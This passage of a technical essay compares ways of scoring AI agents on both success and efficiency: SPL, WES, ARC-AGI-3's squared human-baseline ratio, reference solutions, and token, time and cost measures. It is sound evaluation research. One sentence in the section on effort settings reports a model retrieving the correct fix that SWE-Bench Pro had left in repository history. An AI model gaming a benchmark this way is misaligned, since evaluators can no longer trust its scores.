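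$$\text{multiplier} = 1 - (1-\text{SR})\,\frac{\bar{p}_{\text{fail}}}{M}$$

With this multiplier, the same agent would score about 0.98.

Without a cap, a shortcut on one task can also make up for failures on others. If the human solution takes 10 steps and an agent does the task in 2, the agent earns 5 points. It could then fail four other tasks and its uncapped scores would still average 1.0, the same as for an agent that solved all five in as many steps as the human. Its SPL would be only 0.2, because SPL caps each task's score at 1.

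The multiplier also depends on the step limit $M$, which was 15, 50 or 100 for the agents in the paper. An agent that gives up after 14 steps whenever it fails keeps 7% of its score under a limit of 15 and 86% under a limit of 100, even though it behaves the same way. Abhyankar and colleagues think using each agent's own limit is fairest, since a higher limit lets an agent spend more steps on a task.

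Because WES mixes these effects, dividing an agent's success rate by its WES does not give the number of extra steps it took. However, the paper's statement that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary is based on that division.

### Three agents with the same SPL

To compare the scores, consider an example in which three agents attempt the same ten tasks, each with a reference solution of 10 actions and a limit of 30. Agent A solves all ten but takes 20 actions each time. Agent B solves five in 10 actions each and runs to the limit on the rest. Agent C solves the same five in 10 actions each and stops after 3 actions on the rest.

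| Agent | Tasks solved | Actions per success | Actions per failure | Success rate | SPL | WES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | none failed | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Agent A has no failures to average, so the WES formula is undefined for it. The table treats the missing term as zero.

If only success and the number of actions matter, C is better than B however we weight them, because it solves every task B solves in the same number of actions and uses fewer actions on the tasks it fails. Success rate and SPL give B and C the same score. WES ranks C higher but exaggerates the gap by giving B no credit for its five perfect solutions. The multiplier weighted by failure rate would give A 0.5, B 0.25 and C 0.475.

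Choosing between A and C is different because each is better at something. A completes twice as many tasks but uses 200 actions in total, compared with 65 for C. If nobody else can do the work, A is the obvious choice. If a person takes over whatever the agent cannot finish, C may be preferable because it hands over a difficult task after 3 actions. The right choice depends on how harmful failures and delays are, which the table does not show. Each formula builds in a different answer, with success rate putting A far ahead, SPL making the two equal and WES putting A slightly ahead.

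A competition has to name a winner, so its organisers must choose some way to combine the results. Long and Fox distinguish this from scientific evaluation, which can keep the results separate. In their analysis of the third planning competition, they compared planners two at a time and tested running time and plan quality separately. They used the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between two planners instead of averaging their sizes. This let them check whether one planner was consistently better without deciding how many seconds a shorter plan was worth.

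### Differences, ratios and squares

Plancraft measures excess actions as a difference, while SPL uses a ratio. The same run can look very different under the two measures, and squaring the ratio changes how it looks again.

| Reference length | Agent's actions | Excess actions | Ratio | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
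| 10 | 30 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 26 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Suppose two agents each solve a task that needs one action and a task that needs 25, and each agent wastes two actions in total. The first agent wastes one action on each task, so its SPL is the average of 0.50 and 0.96, or 0.73. The second wastes both on the long task and has an SPL of 0.96. If every action takes the same amount of money or time, the agents used equal amounts, because both took 28 actions, and the number of wasted actions is the better measure. A ratio such as SPL makes more sense if longer tasks offer more opportunities for waste, because it then shows how often the agent goes wrong relative to the amount of work.

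Differences are also less sensitive to an imperfect reference. If someone finds a shorter solution to a task, the excess of every agent that solved it rises by the same amount. The gaps between agents that solved the same tasks do not change, so the reversal in Seipp's example could not occur. However, a failure has no natural score when measured as a difference, so an evaluator would have to decide how many excess actions it should count as, which is the same value judgement in another form.

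A more general score raises the ratio to a power $k$:

$$\text{Score}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)^{k}$$

Setting $k = 0$ gives the success rate, and $k = 1$ gives SPL. With $k = 2$, an agent that solves every task in twice the reference length scores the same as one that solves a quarter of the tasks at the reference length and fails the rest. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games, uses a squared ratio. In the three-agent example, squaring reduces A's score to 0.25 and leaves B and C at 0.5. B then ranks above A despite solving half as many tasks with the same total number of actions. B ranks above A for any $k$ above 1 and below A for any $k$ below 1.

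Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for each extra action up to twice the reference length and reduces it beyond that. With a reference length of 10, the first extra action lowers the plain score by 0.09 and the squared score by 0.17, while going from 29 actions to 30 lowers them by 0.011 and 0.008. A squared score is therefore good at separating agents that are already close to the reference but poor at separating very wasteful ones.

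The planning competition's scoring for speed uses another shape. As Taitler and colleagues describe it, a planner that solves a problem in one second or less gets 1 point, and a planner that takes $T$ seconds, up to a limit of 300, gets

$$1 - \frac{\log T}{\log 300}$$

Each doubling of the time lowers the score by the same 0.12 points, which suits problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. The logarithmic score also reaches zero at the time limit, so a planner that succeeds just before the limit gets almost nothing. Under SPL, by contrast, a run that succeeds on the last of 30 permitted actions, with a reference length of 10, still scores 0.33.

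### Reporting success at several lengths

An evaluator can postpone the choice of exchange rate by reporting how many tasks an agent solves within a given multiple of the reference length. Anderson and colleagues suggested something close to this as a supplement to SPL. Let $F(x)$ be the share of all episodes in which the agent succeeds with a ratio of at least $x$. SPL is the area under that curve:

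$$\text{SPL} = \int_0^1 F(x)\,dx$$

Agent A's curve stays at 100% until $x$ reaches 0.5, then drops to zero. Agent B's curve is 50% throughout. The areas are equal, but the curves show that A is reliable and slow, while B is quick on half the tasks and fails the others.

A few points on the curve may be enough. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on computer interfaces, reports both the share of tasks an agent passes and the share it passes within the number of steps a person took. Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2% of tasks in one setup but only 56.1% within the human step count. Even that step limit was lenient, because one step in that setup could contain up to four actions. GPT-5 mini, using raw screenshots, passed 48.9% of tasks and 19.0% within the human count. These percentages are easier to interpret than an SPL because each is simply the share of tasks the agent finished within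 a limit.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports the share of an agent's successes that took at most one, two and three times the number of human steps. Because these shares exclude failed tasks, an agent that solves only a few easy tasks could look excellent. Multiplying each share by the agent's success rate gives the share of all tasks solved within that limit, which removes the advantage.

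In the three-agent example, A solves none of the tasks within the reference length and all of them within twice that length, while B and C solve 50% at both thresholds. The curves for B and C are identical because failed runs contribute nothing to them. Distinguishing B from C requires another measure, such as the average length of a failed run, which is 30 actions for B and 3 for C.

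## Which reference solution should an agent be measured against?

A score that compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number in a reference solution depends as much on the reference as on the agent. An agent that takes 20 actions has used twice as many as a planner that takes 10, but half as many as a newcomer who takes 40. Benchmark designers have used shortest paths computed with full knowledge of the environment, scripted solvers, demonstrations by people who already know the task, and records of people attempting it for the first time. These references differ mainly in how much the solver knew at the start, and a comparison is fair only if the agent knew about as much.

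### When the agent has to search

SPL uses the shortest path to the goal as its reference, which makes sense when a robot receives the goal's coordinates. In object-goal navigation, the robot receives only a word, such as "towel", and has to find that object in a building it has never seen, so some walking beyond the shortest path is unavoidable.

Suppose a hallway leads to four rooms, each a 5-metre walk away, and a vase is equally likely to be in any of them. The robot has to enter a room to see what is inside. Each wrong room costs it 10 metres there and back, so finding the vase in the $k$-th room takes $5(2k-1)$ metres, while the shortest path is always 5. Even a perfect searcher has an average SPL of only

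$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{7}\right)\approx 0.42$$

A robot that scores 1 in one of these episodes picked the right door by luck.

*STOPWATCH* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) leaves SPL out of its main results for this reason. Its appendix reports SPL alongside a variant, SPL<sub>FE</sub>, whose reference is the distance an exploring expert travelled in the same episode. The expert is a program that keeps heading for the edges of the area it has seen until the goal comes into view. It recognises the goal perfectly because it reads the simulator's labels, but it doesn't know in advance where the goal is.

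The table shows results on 2,309 episodes whose goal categories were not training goals. In the first row, Liu and colleagues told their own system which objects were in view and how far away the goal was.

| System | Success rate | SPL | SPL<sub>FE</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| StopWatch, given the true labels | 91.6 | 48.8 | 68.1 |
| StopWatch | 69.6 | 36.5 | 50.7 |
| LightNav-0 | 60.8 | 28.0 | 38.0 |
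| VLFM | 52.8 | 30.2 | 39.8 |

A reader who saw only an SPL of 48.8 might think the first system was a mediocre navigator, although it found the goal and stopped there in more than nine out of ten episodes. The new reference gives a better idea of how well it searched. But when Liu and colleagues compared StopWatch with five other systems on three benchmarks, SPL and SPL<sub>FE</sub> ranked all six in the same order on each benchmark.

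The expert's path has its own weaknesses as a reference. It records one search, which may have started with the wrong room, and the cap at 1 means an agent gains nothing by searching better than the expert. Liu and colleagues also trained StopWatch on this expert's demonstrations, so imitation could inflate its score, as it did when a fine-tuned model imitated Plancraft's planner. There is little sign of this on the benchmark in the table, where changing the reference raised StopWatch's score by 39% and the other five systems' scores by 32% to 47%.

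Running the expert also exposed errors in the goal test. Under the benchmark's official rules, the expert succeeded in only 72% of episodes. In many of the episodes counted as failures, it had stopped at a suitable object that was labeled differently in the data, such as a couch labeled "sofa". After Liu and colleagues merged such names and removed episodes with wrong labels, the expert succeeded in 96%.

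### A solver that sees what the agent sees

A reference solution that uses full knowledge of the environment is a fair standard when the agent has that knowledge too. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani et al., 2025) adapts BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors and keys, for language models. In the original version, the agent and the scripted bot that solves the tasks both see only part of the grid, so both have to explore. *LLM-BabyBench* gives the models the coordinates of every object in text and rewrites the bot to use the same complete view. The bot's routes are close to the shortest possible, and models rarely find shorter ones.

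In the planning task, a model writes out all its moves at once. Its efficiency is the bot's number of moves divided by the model's, averaged over successful plans. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 77.2% of attempts with an efficiency of 0.955. Its success rate fell from 99.7% on tasks that took the bot at most 10 moves to 22.2% on tasks that took more than 30, but its efficiency stayed within four percentage points across grid sizes.

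The model's written reasoning suggests why. It would propose an L-shaped route to the target, check the list of objects for obstacles, and shift the route by a row or column if it found one. A clear route of this kind is about as short as any route can be, and the plan usually fails if there isn't one. A model that only tries direct routes will rarely produce a long detour, so an efficiency near 1 can come from a limited method as well as from skilful planning. These models ran with extended reasoning at its default setting, and Malek and colleagues note that more computation might let them handle longer plans.

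### Matching the reference action by action

Some benchmarks check whether the agent chose the same actions as the reference solution, which is a much stricter test than comparing solution lengths.

The reference solution for the green bed task has the agent smelt the cactus and move the dye before moving the white bed. An agent could instead move the white bed first and then do the rest in the same order. Both routes take four actions and end with a green bed, so the second route has no excess actions and an SPL of 1. But if an evaluator compares the two routes position by position, only the last action matches.

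Evaluators sometimes have to compare an agent's actions with a recorded route because of how the designers stored the environment. Mind2Web, an early dataset of tasks on real websites, consists of saved pages. Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025) point out in *UI-CUBE* that this restricts agents to replaying a recorded route. If an agent opens a menu that the original user never opened, no saved page shows what would have happened, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the alternative would have worked.

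Softer measures of agreement give partial credit. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, compare an agent's sequence of tool calls with a reference sequence in three ways:

- Tool-set F1 measures the overlap between the two sets of calls and ignores order.
- Sequence similarity is the length of the longest series of calls that appears in both in the same order, divided by the length of the longer sequence.
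- Prefix match gives credit for the calls that agree before the first difference, with more weight on the earliest ones.

These measures would give the reordered green bed scores of 1, 0.75 and 0. Three of the four actions appear in the same relative order in both plans, but the plans differ from the start. An evaluator could therefore call the same correct plan a perfect match or a complete mismatch, depending on the measure.

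Ouajdi and colleagues report agreement with the reference sequence separately from answer quality because several sequences can solve the same task. They first ran a sequence of tools and then had a model write three requests that the sequence would satisfy. All three requests share that sequence as their reference, but one is deliberately vague, which leaves more room for other valid approaches.

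Their results also show that agreement with the reference solution can reveal little about the outcome. Two fine-tuned models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, both had a tool-set F1 of 0.57, but the smaller one produced a final answer on 59.5% of tasks and the larger one on 86.0%. Their answers overlapped with the reference answers to about the same small degree. Agreement can help a developer find where an agent chose an unsuitable tool, but it measures efficiency less well than plan length does, because it penalizes a different plan even when that plan is just as short.

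### Comparing agents with first-time users

No planner exists for office software, so people are a natural reference, but their step counts depend on how well they know the program. Cristescu and colleagues recruited people who had never used the applications in UI-CUBE, a benchmark of 226 tasks that range from setting a date to filing an expense report. These participants succeeded on 97.9% of simple tasks in an average of 5.6 steps and on 61.2% of complex tasks in an average of 41.4 steps.

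The table gives each agent's step count as a multiple of the human average, along with its success rate on complex tasks at the same screen resolution. The researchers work for UiPath, an automation company that built three of the five agents. All the models date from 2025.

| Agent | Steps, simple tasks | Steps, complex tasks | Success, complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5× | 1.2× | 13.4% |
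| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 1.9× | 1.2× | 16.4% |
| UiPath with GPT-5 mini | 1.8× | 1.4× | 26.9% |
| UiPath with GPT-5 | 1.6× | 1.7× | 28.4% |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 3.3× | 2.1× | 11.9% |

Surprisingly, most agents have better ratios on complex tasks, even though they often failed them. Cristescu and colleagues take the 1.2 ratio as a sign that efficiency carries over from simple tasks. Another possible explanation is selection. If the ratios cover only completed tasks, an agent that finishes 13% of the complex tasks has probably finished the shortest ones, while the human average includes long ones. Except for Claude, the agents that solved more of the complex tasks did have higher ratios, as we would expect if selection were the cause. Comparing agent and human steps on the same completed tasks would show which explanation is right.

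These ratios would also be higher against experienced staff, who already know where the right menu is. A company deciding whether to give a trained clerk's work to an agent would want that comparison. First-time users are the better reference for an agent that has not used the software before.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

The most developed use of first-time players is in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and accepts a few keys, an undo command or a click on a cell. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, then use them to complete a series of levels that get harder.

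An action is a turn that affects the state of the game, so reasoning and tool calls inside the agent don't count. This avoids the uncertainty over what Plancraft's plan lengths include, but it also lets an agent do more computation without raising its action count. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could run its own code, and for a maze game it wrote programs that modelled the guards and searched for a route. Any moves it tried out in those programs weren't counted. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges, the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Action counts therefore measure how much experience of the game an agent needed, not how much thinking it did.

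The score for level $l$ compares the agent's actions, $a_l$, with a human baseline, $h_l$:

$$S_l = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^{2}\right)$$

An unfinished level scores 0, and a level that takes the agent ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1%. The score for a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completed the first $k$, is then

$$E = \min\!\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

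Each level's weight is its number, so in a five-level game the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. The first term in the bracket caps the score so that an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by playing the earlier ones very efficiently. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose an agent completes four levels of a five-level game:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Squared ratio | Level score |
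|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not finished | – | 0 |

The weighted sum is 1.00 + 2.30 + 0.75 + 4.00 = 8.05. Dividing by 15 gives 0.537, which is below the ceiling of 10/15, so the agent scores 53.7% for the game. The agent completed 80% of the levels, but its success rate would be 0 if success required completing all of them.

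The formula printed in the paper appears to misplace the cap. It puts the cap inside the square, as $\min(1.15,\ h_l/a_l)^2$, which would allow a level score of up to 1.32 and raise the example to 56.0%. But the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum for a level, and ARC Prize's scoring documentation gives the same limit. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also writes the official scorer with the cap outside the square.

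### Which human sets the baseline?

ARC Prize paid members of the public a fixed fee, plus $5 for each game they solved, to attend 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and a game entered the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the benchmark paper reports 486 across 414 candidate games.

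*ARC-AGI-3* derives several possible references from the recordings. One is an estimated optimal playthrough, the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the game. Another combines the best first attempt at each level, whoever made it. The difference between the two is roughly the number of actions it takes to find out how the game works. Scoring against the optimal playthrough would be unfair to agents that have to search, as SPL is, so the official baseline comes from first attempts.

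ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline, but changed this after noticing that luck could decide the result. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could put the lowest action count out of reach, however well the player did afterwards. The second-best of ten players probably made some lucky choices, and an agent that chose differently would lose credit. The baseline is now the median player, or the slower of the two middle players when the number of players is even.

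ARC Prize also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, a player could beat the baseline comfortably on every level but one and still finish below 100%. Together the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both humans and AI.

The median covers only people who completed the level, so it sets a higher standard than the typical participant's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published recordings that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The median can also rest on very few people. In the public game sp80, 2 of 12 players reached the end, so the slower of those two sets the baseline for the last level.

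When only two or three people finished a game, the second-best player is also the new median, so the change made no difference to the final level, which carries the most weight. According to ARC Prize's published counts, this applies to 5 of the 25 public games. The new rule reduces the effect of luck mainly on levels that many people completed.

### What a low score can hide

An agent that finishes a whole game can score lower than one that finishes only the first level. If an agent completes all five levels of a game but takes four times as many actions as the human baseline, it scores 6.25%. An agent that matches the baseline on the introductory level and never completes another scores 6.7%. Anyone judging from the scores alone whether an agent can finish these games would get the wrong answer.

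The foundation's defence is that it did not set out to measure whether agents finish. Its paper defines intelligence as efficiency in learning something new, and describes an agent that blindly tries many options as less intelligent than one that quickly works out the rules. The foundation considers the plain ratio too lenient because an agent that took twice as many actions as a human would still earn half the credit. The concern about blind search had some basis, since both leading entries in a 2025 preview competition tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination.

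This justifies penalising inefficient play, but the penalised score should be reported with the number of levels completed. That number is easy to publish and would show whether a score of 6% came from slow completion or from failure.

OpenAI objected instead that the official harness held its models back. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this harness. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the same model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

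ARC Prize had kept the harness minimal to compare models on equal terms and avoid rewarding human effort spent tailoring software to the games. Its co-founder, François Chollet, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general-purpose settings acceptable if they are available to all customers and were not developed for the benchmark. He said that using different settings for different providers makes comparisons less equal, but that this is tolerable if the results include the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports results from both the standard harness and an adapted harness that uses the provider's own way of managing long conversations.

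Reporting can easily lose this distinction. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how coverage of GPT-6 Astra, including TNW's own, compared the model's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score came from the adapted harness and the second from the standard one. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness, 34 points above its score at maximum reasoning in the standard one.

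### When agents match the reference

Scores rose from almost zero to the top of the scale between March and September 2026. The table covers the semi-private games, which ARC Prize withholds from the public and uses to test commercial models.

| Time in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
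| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

At its maximum reasoning setting in the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays within the human range. ARC Prize had expected agents to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. LLM-BabyBench shows a similar pattern, in which models either succeed with short plans or fail outright. Where this holds, a score that combines success and efficiency mostly reflects success, and the efficiency term does little to separate the strongest agents.

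The higher cap also lets an agent score 100% without matching the median player's efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize has said that 100% means the agent matched or beat it on every level. In a five-level game, an agent that earns 1.15 on levels 2 to 5 has a weighted sum of at least 16.1, above the 15 needed for 100%, so it can be very slow on level 1 and still get a perfect score. Earning 1.15 on a level takes only about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise the score for that level.

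Han and colleagues' results show that the cap can hide large differences in how many actions agents take. Their harness lets a model look back at stored images of the game, and with it both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 25 public games. On the game wa30, both scored 100, although Claude took 612 actions and GPT took 986, against human baselines that add up to 1,843. Across all the games, Claude scored 100 and GPT scored 99. The difference came entirely from the game ls20, where GPT took 1,135 actions against a human total of 776. Han and colleagues therefore also report total actions, which were 7,302 for Claude and 9,126 for GPT.

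Claude's total is 57.4% below the human total, but Han and colleagues told the models to finish in as few actions as possible, whereas ARC Prize told human players only to win and tied their bonus to solving games. Some of the gap may come from people who were happy to experiment. The models were also released after the public games, so Han and colleagues cannot rule out that the models' training data included those games.

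Once agents pass the baseline, a score near 100% shows that they can learn these games in no more actions than a capable newcomer, but evaluators can no longer use it to rank them. Evaluators can still compare two agents by counting actions on the levels both completed. To find out how many actions agents still waste, they could use the optimal playthrough as a reference, as long as they treat its action count as a lower limit that no first-time player should be expected to reach.

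## What does each extra step cost, and how should cost be reported?

Action counts and scores that count steps, such as SPL and WES, weight every step equally, but an LLM agent's fortieth step usually costs much more than its first. The model keeps no memory between calls, so on every step the harness typically resends the instructions and everything the agent has done and observed so far. The provider charges for all of that text each time.

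### Why later steps cost more

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Suppose the instructions take up $b$ tokens and each step adds $a$ tokens to the history. Step $k$ then reads $b + a(k-1)$ tokens, and a run of $n$ steps reads

$$\text{Input tokens} = nb + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, adds 1,000 tokens to its history at each step, and rereads all the earlier text before each new step. It processes 65,000 input tokens in a 10-step run and 860,000 in a 40-step run, so four times as many steps require about 13 times as many input tokens.

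*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured token use on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. Eight models each attempted every issue four times. On average, an issue took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and input tokens accounted for most of the cost.

With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt begins with the same text. History compression shortens the prompt by summarising or dropping old steps. The table applies both to the example above and gives costs in equivalent full-price tokens, assuming that a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price.

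| What the harness sends | 10 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no caching | 65,000 | 860,000 |
| Full history, cached | 16,400 | 122,900 |
| Last ten steps only, no caching | 65,000 | 425,000 |
| Last ten steps only, cached | 16,400 | 314,300 |

Caching cuts the cost of the 40-step run by 86%, but that run still costs 7.5 times as much as the 10-step run. Abhyankar and colleagues point out that keeping only the last ten steps makes the cost of each later step constant. With caching on, however, this costs more than sending the full history, because dropping the oldest step changes the text right after the instructions, so only the instructions can still be read from the cache. Compressing the history periodically would invalidate the cache less often.

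Compression can also remove something the agent needs, as when the official ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's oldest messages. *SWE-AGILE* (2026) trains a coding agent to work with a shortened history from the start. The agent keeps detailed reasoning only for its most recent two to five steps, so old reasoning doesn't accumulate in its history.

### Where the time and money go

Abhyankar and colleagues timed two desktop agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks. On each step, both agents take a screenshot, use a large model to plan the next action, and use a small "grounding" model to turn the plan into screen coordinates. Agent S2 then uses the large model to check whether the action worked. GTA1 generates several plans in parallel and uses a judge model to pick one.

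| Share of task time | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflection | 33.6% | – |
| Judging | – | 22.5% |
| Looking up past experience | 3.1% | – |
| Grounding | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Taking screenshots | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Clicking and typing | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The actions took less than 2% of the time. Calls to large models took nearly all the rest, and they slowed down as the history grew, so a late step could take three times as long as an early one.

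The agents also differed in how long a step took. Both created a user account with access to a single folder, Agent S2 in 50 steps and GTA1 in 54. But Agent S2 took over 40 minutes and GTA1 took almost twice that, mainly because of GTA1's parallel planning and repeated judging. Comparing only step counts would make the two agents look nearly equal.

Abhyankar and colleagues report that GTA1 cost $2.43 per task on average, but their token counts and prices give a total of about $307 for the 39 tasks, or $7.87 each. The two averages can't both be right if they cover the same runs, and the true average may be well above $2.43. Readers can spot this discrepancy only because the paper includes the token counts.

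In one failed run, the task was to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. The planner correctly decided to click the list of search engines, but the grounding model kept returning coordinates near the tabs at the top of the window. The agent repeated this mistake from step 23 to step 41, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. It eventually reached its 100-step limit. A success rate counts this run as one failure and an action count includes the loop as 19 steps, but neither measures the time or money spent.

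### When action counts and cost disagree

Many models now generate reasoning before they act. Users usually can't read all of it, but providers bill it as output. Because this reasoning doesn't change the environment, an agent can cost far more to run without taking any extra actions.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested this with the effort setting many providers offer to control how much a model reasons. They ran eight models at several settings on two question-answering benchmarks and two agent benchmarks. To keep differences in success from affecting the comparison, they compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every setting. On these tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

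Some of the extra cost came from longer runs. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from low increased its average number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4, a factor of 1.9. Input cost rose from $0.17 to $0.60, a factor of 3.5, which is close to what we would expect if input grows with the square of run length. Total cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, so more than half of the increase came from output, including hidden reasoning. Some of the extra work was looking up the correct fix, which the benchmark had left in the history of many code repositories. The model did this much more often at high effort.

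Turning reasoning off can also make a run more expensive. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 5.4 calls per task at low effort and 21.5 with no reasoning, which cost 4.58 times as much. Without reasoning, the model produced less output per call, but it made many more calls and had to reprocess its history repeatedly. Neither the number of actions nor the amount of reasoning is enough on its own to predict the cost of a run.

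A harness can also change the number of model calls without changing what the agent does. In the human solutions that Abhyankar and colleagues recorded, a spreadsheet task took 13.2 actions on average, but a person could have planned them from 4.5 views of the screen. An agent that planned the same way would need about a third as many calls. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) turned sequences of tool calls that agents repeat across tasks into single tools. This cut model calls by up to 11.9% and raised the success rate by up to 4.2 percentage points.

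The time an agent takes may not track its number of steps or its cost in money. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 hacking exercises that involved breaking into a deliberately insecure website and retrieving a hidden string. Three of the setups used GPT-5. The first was an "executor" that did everything itself, the second added an evaluator that could reject the executor's proposed actions, and the third added a planner that drew up a strategy first. The fourth setup was Claude Code, a general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.5. All four solved 19 of the 30 tasks at least once.

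| Setup | Steps per run | Cost per run | Time per run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 31.6 | $0.90 | 337 s | 45 of 90 |
| Executor and evaluator | 28.8 | $0.64 | 799 s | 50 of 90 |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 24.1 | $0.59 | 926 s | 53 of 90 |
| Claude Code | 45.5 | $1.26 | 285 s | 19 of 30 |

The setup with a planner took the fewest steps and cost the least, but it was the slowest. Claude Code was the fastest, although it took the most steps and cost the most. This is partly because the step count leaves out the evaluator's calls, which take time.

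Reading and writing also take very different amounts of time. Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Effi*, fitted an equation to more than 500,000 calls to GPT-4o mini:

$$\text{Seconds per call} = 1.457 + 0.00004266 \times \text{input tokens} + 0.004999 \times \text{output tokens}$$

An output token takes about 117 times as long as an input token in this equation, but it costs only four times as much with o3, the model GTA1 used. An agent that writes more and reads less can therefore be both cheaper and slower. Fan and colleagues use the equation to remove delays caused by busy networks and different hardware, but because they apply it to every model they test, it also removes real differences in speed between models.

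### Cost per success

The simplest way to combine cost with success is to divide everything spent, failures included, by the number of successes:

$$\text{Cost per success} = \frac{\text{total spending}}{\text{number of successes}} = \frac{\text{average cost per episode}}{\text{success rate}}$$

In the hacking exercises, the executor alone cost $0.90 per run and succeeded in half its runs, so each success cost $1.80. Each success cost $1.15 with an evaluator added, $1.00 with a planner added as well, and $1.99 with Claude Code. All four setups solved 19 tasks, but each success cost about twice as much with Claude Code as with the executor, evaluator and planner together.

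*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to individual problems. If a model solves a problem with probability $R$ and each attempt costs $C$, it needs $1/R$ attempts on average, so the expected cost of a correct answer is $C/R$. This cost is infinite if the model never solves the problem. To avoid infinities, and to tell whether a model is worth using at all, the paper includes a human expert as an alternative. It takes the cost of the model or the expert, whichever is cheaper, for each problem and averages these costs over the benchmark.

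Erol and colleagues tested this on questions with single answers, not on agents. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition math problems, the average cost was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini. GPT-4o mini was cheap to run but failed so often that the expert had to solve most of the problems. They also found that having a model answer three or four times and take a vote saved no money on any of the six benchmarks, because the extra answers cost more than they were worth.

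The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that someone can tell when one has succeeded. It is also easy to misread when applied to a whole benchmark. Suppose two agents each cost $1 per attempt. The first always solves the same 50 tasks out of 100, and the second has a 50% chance on every task. Both cost $2 per success, but with retries the second could finish all 100 tasks for about $200, while the first would never finish more than 50.

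The hacking agents resemble the first case. The setup with a planner solved 16 tasks in all three attempts and failed another 11 every time. Its cost of $1.00 per success is little help in estimating what it would cost to solve those 11, so reports should give the number of tasks the agent solved at least once alongside the cost per success.

Cost per success can also favour a weak agent. Consider three agents:

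| Agent | Success rate | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
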